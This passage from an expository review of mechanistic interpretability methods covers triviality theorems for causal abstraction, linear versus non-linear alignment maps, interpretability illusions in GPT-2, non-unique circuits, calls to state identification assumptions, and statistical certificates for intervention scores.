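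Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than the original ones. They think it probably applies to all the causal accounts of implementation that philosophers had proposed, which would include Chalmers's. Chalmers required the parts of a system to interact in the right way, and the theorem satisfies that requirement by redefining the parts.

### Learning a map from examples

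Even if a map exists, researchers may not be able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on test data that they hadn't used in training. With the identity map, they patched whole neurons and searched for the best ones. Linear maps were rotations, as in distributed alignment search, with reflections also permitted. The third kind was a reversible neural network, which splits the activations into two halves u and v and computes

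u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, we can undo the steps by subtraction, first v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). A map can stack several such layers, and more layers make it more flexible.

Sutter and colleagues first repeated Geiger, Wu and colleagues' search for three algorithms in a three-layer network trained on the pairs task. Their network answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. With linear maps, they got much the same pattern as before. The two algorithms that compare objects fitted well in the first layer and much worse in the third. When they used a ten-layer reversible network as the map instead, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the comparisons are in the first layer therefore depends on allowing only linear maps.

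They also tried to match networks at earlier stages of training to the algorithm that compares both pairs. Their most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the first layer of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. Simpler maps started with a lower IIA, which rose as the network trained.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models in four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

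Only the two larger models learned this task, yet reversible networks matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes. With random weights, IIA was 100 per cent at every size. The two smaller models were harder to match after training than before it, perhaps because training had concentrated their activations in a few directions.

Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later, and linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance. They repeated the comparison on five versions of the model with different random seeds, and the flexible maps succeeded in most cases. For one version they found no good map, which they attributed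 to poor training of the map.

The theorem covers networks that solve the task. Several of these results go beyond it because they use models with random weights, which don't solve the task. In these cases, the algorithm also can't be an abstraction of the network in the strict sense. When the base and the source are the same input, a patch changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer, which is often wrong for an untrained model. An IIA of 100 per cent is possible only because the test patched between different inputs, where a flexible map can produce whatever activations give the right answer. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the network's accuracy without interventions, as Sutter and colleagues did, but that check wouldn't help with a network that solves the task.

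### The algorithm that would not fit

One algorithm copies the first object into an intermediate variable and then computes the answer in a single step. In the trained network, its IIA was no better than guessing, at about 50 per cent, with every map, even the reversible networks.

The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they had not found one. When they trained the reversible network on the full set of 1,280,000 interventions, it got no more than 55 per cent right, even on the training examples. When they trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it got more than 99 per cent of them right. The map was apparently not flexible enough to fit the larger set.

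They then measured how close together the network places different inputs. The table shows the smallest distance they found between two inputs, or between the activations for two inputs, averaged over ten repetitions:

| | Same result on both comparisons | Different result on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

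The second distance is about twice the first at the input and about 45 times the first by the third layer. The network keeps inputs distinct, but it moves those it can treat alike close together. The identity of the first object is then preserved only in tiny differences, which a map has to magnify greatly to recover it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard take these difficulties as a sign that the maps are contrived, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps in all three layers for the two algorithms that compare objects.

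The failure is still informative. The theorem covers all three algorithms equally, but a map of limited flexibility could match only the two whose variables the network keeps well separated. So when the map is limited, the result depends on how the network is organised, but it is difficult to decide which limit to use.

### Permitting only linear maps

Most researchers use only linear maps because of the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as single directions. An older, stricter view is that neurons are the natural units, in which case researchers should patch whole neurons.

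Requiring a linear map blocks the construction in the proof. Once we choose the directions, the patching formula determines the activations that result from every patch, so we can no longer decide separately what each of the 240 pairs stands for. Linear maps also fit how networks compute, because each layer begins by multiplying its incoming activations by a table of weights. The next layer can therefore read a direction in a single step, whereas unpacking a more complicated code may take several layers.

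The hypothesis is an empirical claim, and it is false for some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded a symbol's identity in the direction of their activations and its position in the size of the activations. When the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along one line, so no linear map could separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that large pretrained language models encode non-linearly.

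Linear methods can work even when activations lie along a curve. Llama's activations for the months form a circle within a flat subspace, and Feucht and colleagues could patch that whole subspace. A linear method fails only if it uses too few dimensions or if the subspace also contains information that the patch should not change.

Searching only for linear codes risks circularity, because researchers will then report only linear codes. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds of map on the same network. They found that linear maps improved as Pythia learned its task, while flexible maps fitted at every stage. They consider this difference suggestive but admit that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes reached an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may partly learn the task instead of finding what the model has learned.

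Linearity does not exclude every spurious match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network, under conditions on how well the activations separate along them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using only linear maps that never lengthen the vectors they convert, which would rule out maps that depend on magnifying tiny differences.

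### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalize those that take more choices to specify. The map in our example needed 240 separate choices, while the rotation by 20 degrees in the earlier example needed one number. If both gave the same IIA, the rotation would be the better explanation.

The same problem came up earlier with probes. A sufficiently complex probe can learn to work out a property from the activations, so its success doesn't show that the network had worked it out. Sutter and colleagues list several responses. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise. Others reported accuracy and complexity together, or counted the length of the description needed to specify both the probe and its errors. None of these settled how much complexity is acceptable, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment maps. If a rotation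 has an IIA of 90 per cent and an eight-layer map has 100, we have no general rule for deciding which to believe. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Researchers have to choose how to measure a map's complexity. A map that is simple when written as a reversible network may be complicated when written another way, so two researchers could rank the same maps differently.

Comparing networks avoids part of the problem. In both sets of experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so we can tell without a cutoff that something relevant had changed inside the network. A researcher who finds that a two-layer map fits a trained model learns more by also finding that the same kind of map fails on the model with random weights.

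### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof lists the answer for each input, so a researcher who had seen only some of the inputs couldn't complete it. This suggests testing maps on inputs that weren't used to find them. Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem's map as a form of extreme overfitting and think generalisation should play a crucial role.

The main Pythia experiments tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in those sentences could also appear in the maps' training data. A further experiment on the largest model used different names for training and testing. The flexible map now failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and the linear map did reasonably well. In the untrained model, the flexible map had probably learned a separate way to make the model output each name, which didn't help with names outside its training data.

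This is a substantial improvement, since the test separates a model that can do the task from one that can't. But a map can also generalise for an uninteresting reason. Suppose again that a network solves the pairs task and keeps all 16 inputs apart. This time, the first coordinate records both members of the first pair and the second records both members of the second, so the input (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes (11, 01).

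If we patch the first coordinate from a run on (0, 1, 1, 1), we get (01, 01), the coordinates of the real input (0, 1, 0, 1). The map converts them to the activations for that input, and the network correctly answers yes because neither pair matches. The algorithm that compares both pairs predicts the same answer. All 256 combinations of base and source succeed in this way, however the network computes its answers.

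The patch in effect edits the input. The result shows that the layer still contains the whole input and that the network answers every input correctly, but it doesn't show that the layer contains the result of a comparison. We didn't need a table of answers, and a map that can read inputs back from activations may work equally well on new inputs. Every patched state is also natural, so requiring patched states to stay close to natural ones wouldn't exclude this map either.

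Something similar could explain the perfect result for the trained Pythia model. The flexible map may have turned the activations for "Kristi gave it to" into those for "Juana gave it to". The model would then answer correctly by whatever method it normally uses, which need not involve a variable for who is giving. Researchers could test for this by trying to split the patched coordinates further, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did when they found that BERT had stored two words instead of the relation between them.

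### Matching the mechanisms one at a time

The definitions so far compare the results of interventions on whole models. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stronger relation called mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each function in the algorithm to correspond to a particular part of the low-level model.

They state the condition in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Let c be one of the algorithm's functions, let π(c) be the corresponding part of the network, and let τ translate low-level values into high-level ones. The condition is

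c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c),

where the operation on the right of each ∘ comes first. We can translate the inputs and then apply the algorithm's function, or run the corresponding part of the network and then translate its output, and the results must be the same. The part π(c) can use only the low-level counterparts of c's own inputs. Englberger and Dhami had independently given a definition that, according to Lorenz and Tull, amounts to the same condition after a correction.

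The condition rules out the map used in the proof, because B₁ depends only on the first pair, but we set its coordinate to the whole input's number, which no part of the network could compute from the first pair alone.

Matching mechanisms one at a time still allows the map that edits the input. Under that map, the first coordinate depends only on the first pair, the second depends only on the second pair, and the answer depends on these two coordinates. Each function in the algorithm therefore has a matching part once we re-describe the layer. The circuit in which D₂ computes the whole answer also passes after translation, because the re-described variable B₂ depends only on the last two inputs. So matching mechanisms one at a time rules out some contrived maps, but it still needs a limit on how we can re-describe the layer beforehand.

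The condition may also be too strict for trained networks if researchers require exact agreement. A direction learned for the first comparison will probably pick up a little influence from the second pair. Lorenz and Tull leave to future work how often typical abstractions satisfy their condition and what it means when they do.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard, by contrast, are willing to accept the theorem's conclusion. If somebody wants to control a network and asks only what would happen under the interventions that the algorithm describes, even a contrived map gives perfect answers. They see the proof as a recipe for constructing such interventions. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that the theorem matches to it, but a true claim of implementation isn't always deeply explanatory. They find it hard to see what more we could ask of a causal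 explanation of one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, but they think we usually want to explain more than that.

One might try to exclude the contrived cases by requiring the network's parts to represent what the algorithm's variables represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard count a part of a system as representing a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property.

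The first criterion doesn't exclude the numbered coordinates, because the number of an input determines everything about it. The second doesn't clearly exclude them either, since changing the coordinate changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The third is more promising. With a perfect match, B₁ is right on every input, so the network never misjudges a pair unless somebody intervenes. To say that a network sometimes mistakes two different objects for the same one, we have to match it to a simple algorithm that fits imperfectly rather than a complicated one that reproduces its errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. The notion of representation therefore already depends on preferring some abstractions to others, so it can't be an independent source of that preference.

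They think the preference comes from what we want explanations to do. Researchers usually want to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after further training, not only on the inputs they have tested, and a "task" usually covers far more cases than anyone has listed. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If our explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down as well. A child who fails with arrows was probably doing something more limited.

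The same reasoning favours maps that use the network's own way of encoding things. If a network has a general method for judging sameness, new kinds of objects should affect the same activations, and a map found with shapes should still work with arrows. We would have no reason to expect this of a map we built by choosing activations to suit the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this reasoning can perhaps partly justify linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

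This response moves the restriction on maps from the definition of implementation to the standards for a good explanation. Researchers still have to justify their choice of map, because readers will treat the claim that a network implements an algorithm as an explanation. Without any restriction on maps, readers would learn little more from that claim than that the network solves the task.

Tying the choice to prediction lets researchers test it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped them predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two amounts, and the altered version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Researchers can use a variable they located with the original prompts to help predict how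 the model will do on the altered ones, but they can't use a table of answers to the original prompts this way because it has no entries for lira.

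## When an intervention works but the explanation may be wrong

Even when a researcher allows only linear maps, intervening on a direction can produce the predicted answers for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the best-known case, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ is disconnected, since it changes with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, since it is 0 on every input but would change the output if somebody set it to another value.

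Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run in which x is 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and patching h₂ alone doesn't change it because h₂ is 0 in both runs.

Now we patch the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂, measured by their sum. The sum is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, so the patching formula adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any pair of inputs, this patch works as well as patching h₃. The position along the diagonal varies between inputs only because h₁ does, and patching it changes the output only through h₂.

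The doubtful assumption here is the alignment map, which treats a mixture of two unrelated units as one variable. No structural law fails, and the diagonal satisfies the definition of abstraction once we rotate the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that another rotation gives the diagonal the role of h₃, so calling the result an "illusion" in this network depends on taking the three units as the natural ones. They think the distinction is less arbitrary in language models, whose components have recognisably different functions.

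### The name task in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Information can therefore bypass an MLP.

Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, the same kind of task as in the Pythia experiments. The model has to complete a sentence about two people with the name that occurs only once. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, the right answer is Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and to later heads that use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute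 almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the signal in that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model assign a higher probability to the repeated name than to the right one. They mainly measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the repeated one. At 100 per cent the average log-odds are zero, and above that they favour the repeated name.

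| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's activations along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, but replacing all of them slightly strengthened it. The MLP converts 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't influence anything later. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if the three main heads that pick the name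 could not read it. Dropping the disconnected part of the learned direction there made little difference.

The direction still worked on new names and sentence templates, so the search had not simply overfitted to its examples. But the researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the original direction need not be anything GPT-2 had learned.

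They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Patching a single direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Editing a fact by changing one layer's weights can likewise succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

These results could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel each other out, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real about the model. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. By their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

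### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, responded two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to h₃ in the copying network, which both sides accept as a faithful direction. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so we can split the direction (0, 0, 1) into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching h₃ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the second part raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the effect.

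This calculation leaves the second part with a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires directions of length one. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues did rescale their directions, and Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. Rescaling instead restores the full effect, and the output is 5 again. But the diagonal direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one. So the rescaled test can't distinguish the two in the copying network, though it can in GPT-2, where hundreds of dimensions affect the MLP's output.

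Wu and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Natural inputs also vary activations in dimensions that later layers ignore. In the copying network, for example, every change of input changes h₁ and h₃ by the same amount. A direction that follows how the activations vary will therefore often have a disconnected part, and having one is not by itself a reason to reject the direction.

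They also questioned the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they considered a null result, and they argued that a log-odds measure can make a trivial change look large. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference for that name without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that several components usually contribute to a decision. Three components that each moved the log-odds this far would reverse the answer.

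Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in the factual experiments was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, so we would not expect it to work for other facts.

The two groups agree more about GPT-2 than the exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues searched again for the name signal and found an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4 per cent in the MLP. Neither group thinks the MLP represents the order of the names, but they disagree about whether a researcher using the method properly would conclude that it does.

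### What has followed since

That exchange is now almost three years old, and later work has explained more generally how part of a network's state can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the effect of patching a direction d is approximately

(d · Δ) × (d · w),

where Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations and w records how strongly the output responds to each activation. The first factor measures how much the runs differ along d, and the second measures how much the output depends on d. A diagonal direction can get one factor from each of two unrelated units.

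The formula is exact for the copying network. With inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Patching h₃ raises the output by 4, and so does patching the diagonal on which h₁ and h₂ rise together. Patching the other diagonal, on which one rises as the other falls, lowers the output by 4. The three effects add up to 4, the effect of patching everything. If we patch h₁ and h₂ in full, the effects of the two diagonals cancel and the output stays at 1. In general, patching a part raises the output more than patching the whole state does exactly when patching the rest lowers the output.

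Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual objective for training the search, cross-entropy. It favors directions that make the desired answer more probable, even after the patch has had as much effect as a real change of input. In one example, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B is given a film review and predicts either "great" or "terrible". Replacing the whole last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the review, but patching a learned direction in that state moved the log-odds three times as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of replacing the input, the patch's effect came close to it across fourteen models.

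They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful exceeds this baseline, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent, so exceeding it doesn't show that a direction is illusory. The MLP result is more suspicious because patching the whole MLP had only a very small effect, and in the wrong direction.

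In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that an illusion like Makelov and colleagues' can arise without a disconnected direction or a dormant one. In English, the gender of a subject doesn't affect whether its verb is singular or plural, but they trained an alignment map on Pythia-1B so that patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made a plural verb more likely. The map joins a direction that separates the sentences by gender to a direction that controls the verb's number. The model may use both directions for different purposes. The patched state may therefore be one that the model often reaches on other inputs, so checking for unnatural activations could miss the problem.

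Nobody would propose that algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues' other main case is harder to dismiss. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that a model adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for carrying the one. If it does, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to locate this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map located it. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so addition hardly seems to depend on those dimensions, although other parts of the model may have compensated.

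They also checked how the two dimensions were organised. In the carrying task, the prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the perpendicular one. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the prompts separated along the same direction that changed the output. The patches worked in both tasks, so IIA couldn't reveal this difference. The check does reveal it, though it doesn't prove that a match is genuine.

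These cases all depend on the alignment map, but the map needs less freedom than in the theorem that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Methods for detecting these cases are also hard to evaluate when nobody knows the true mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by giving real models artificial pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The researchers then know which interventions succeed through an artificial pathway and can test whether a detector identifies them.

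### Many explanations for one network

A match that involves no contrived direction may still be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are subsets of a network's nodes and connections that reproduce some behaviour. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

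They deleted every possible combination of nodes and connections and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. Then they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables. Both algorithms fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it. They had counted 56 possible algorithms, so a full search might have found more.

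In the earlier network, A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Several circuits fit this network, because A alone, B alone, and both together all give the right answers. The circuit with only A omits the route through B, which amounts to a false claim about missing arrows. If the claim were true, silencing A would change the answer when the input is 1, but in the full network B keeps the answer at 1. Deleting everything outside the circuit can't reveal the error, because it also deletes the route through B.

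The interpretations come from the researcher's choice of where to set the threshold between 0 and 1, which is part of the alignment map. When a neuron produces several distinct activations, the researcher can set the threshold in several places, and the same neuron can count as a different logic gate depending on which one they choose.

Some of the 159 placements may not conflict in any important way. If a network computes a value in one layer and passes it to the next, a researcher could correctly find the same variable in both. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two locations as two incompatible explanations because each describes a different route from input to output. Their totals therefore include both conflicting accounts of the mechanism and multiple descriptions of the same mechanism.

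The problem got worse in larger networks. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Selecting for simplicity was not enough to identify a single circuit.

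They couldn't search a large network in full. But in one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Researchers have since taken the question to language models, with mixed results:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits are still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits that look different can do the same job, so several of them may describe one mechanism.
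- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives often turn up when the model is uncertain, and less often when it is confident. Setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from other runs give completely different verdicts on the same neurons.

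The last result means that the claim "this neuron matters" is incomplete until we know what the researcher replaced the neuron's activation with. A neuron can be necessary under one kind of intervention but not another, without any inconsistency in the network.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the XOR network's answers can use any of the 85 circuits. To disable a behaviour, though, a researcher needs to know about the alternatives, because the network could produce the same behaviour through another circuit.

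### Credit for the wrong input

A forum post called *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents an even simpler failure, without learned directions or redundant routes. A model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate node X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. The input X₂ does not affect the output. We test the model only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

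The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We deliberately match Y₁ with the wrong input, X₂, and then match Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅. The post requires the two models to agree under every intervention on the intermediate node:

| Input | Intervention | X₂, X₃, X₅ in the model | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
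| (0, 0) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The results match in the first four rows and for the remaining interventions on the two permitted inputs. The algorithm therefore passes the test, even though it attributes the output to an input that has no effect. The mistake is visible only in the last row, which the test excludes.

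The assumption of independent variation fails because no run gives the two inputs different values. The range of interventions was also too narrow to include setting only X₂ to 1 from (0, 0), where the algorithm would predict an output of 1 but the model would still output 0. Since the two inputs always agree, we could treat them as a single node, but then the experiment would support only the claim that their shared value determines the output. The same problem arose with labels in the earlier network whose two comparisons always agreed.

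One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about the inputs, and gave a general proof. Given any algorithm that fits a model on n inputs, we can build another model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on one more, so no finite set of tests can rule out such a difference. The post's author agreed that we need assumptions to exclude such cases, and urged interpretability researchers to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

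Another commenter suggested attaching the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. Networks often learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs, and we might want to explain those without covering every exception. The author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good, because X₂ still doesn't produce the output.

I think the author is right about this example, though a condition does at least tell readers where to look for trouble.

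 A researcher can do better still by running the network on (1, 0), even if no natural input looks like that.

### Stating the assumptions

In statistics, an identification assumption, such as the exclusion restriction in the training lottery, lets a researcher draw a causal conclusion from the evidence. In *Position*, Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions. They distinguish identification from validation, which reports how well an explanation did on some measure. A high IIA is a validation result. It supports a claim about the mechanism only if the search did not find a spurious match, and IIA alone can't establish that.

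Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation measure as causal support, and three more did so with caveats. Only two clearly distinguished validation from causal support, and both were critiques of existing methods, one of them Makelov and colleagues' paper on the illusion. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

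In a second audit, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year of 30 papers, and again recorded no dedicated sections. This adds little to the first audit, because an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. The coders agreed on whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions for only 57 per cent of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

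Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
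5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

For the name task in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant route, that patching doesn't activate a parallel one, and that the difference in log-odds measures the behaviour being studied. Makelov and colleagues' experiments are directly relevant to the second assumption. In the two-input puzzle, an author would have to state that the inputs were always equal, and a reviewer could then ask for a run in which they differ.

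Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The requirement to name a finding that would count against each assumption is probably the best protection, since it is hard to meet with a stock phrase.

### What a statistical certificate guarantees

Suppose a researcher has stated the claim precisely and now wants to know whether a reported score is reliable. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee treats the score as an average,

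θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another, and Y is the score for one run, between 0 and 1. The method gives an interval that contains θ with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

An ordinary confidence interval requires the researcher to fix the number of runs in advance. Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes the usual 95 per cent misleading. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, whose intervals are all correct at once with the stated probability, so it is safe to stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of error δ among the checks, giving the nth check a share of

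δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ, however long the experiment lasts, but using them makes the interval wider. After 5,000 runs, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary interval based on the same kind of bound.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so we can discard any value once the gambler betting against it has done so. Bets against wrong values reach that point faster when the scores vary little, so this version needs far fewer runs when a simplified model nearly always agrees with the network.

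Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One simplified network kept half of the 512 units in a layer. When each unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, the betting method needed 64 runs to certify at least 90 per cent agreement, while the simpler bound needed 1,141. When the chance was one in two, estimated agreement fell to 69 per cent, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90 per cent.

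Researchers can also run more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, then give those runs less weight so that the average still reflects the original distribution. If they compare many circuits and report the best, they have to divide the allowed chance of error among all the circuits they compared.

The guarantee covers only the average score for the stated inputs and interventions. It doesn't rule out other explanations. Asiaee evaluated circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads on GPT-2's name task. The betting method needed between 102 and 118 runs to certify that each circuit recovered at least 90 per cent of the normal behaviour on average.

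Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a causal quantity and identifying the causal structure, and claims to address only estimation. In the two-input puzzle, the faulty algorithm agrees with the model in every permitted test, so the method would correctly certify a high score. More runs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) would only raise the certified minimum. The method could detect the error only if the researcher included an input such as (1, 0) in the stated distribution.
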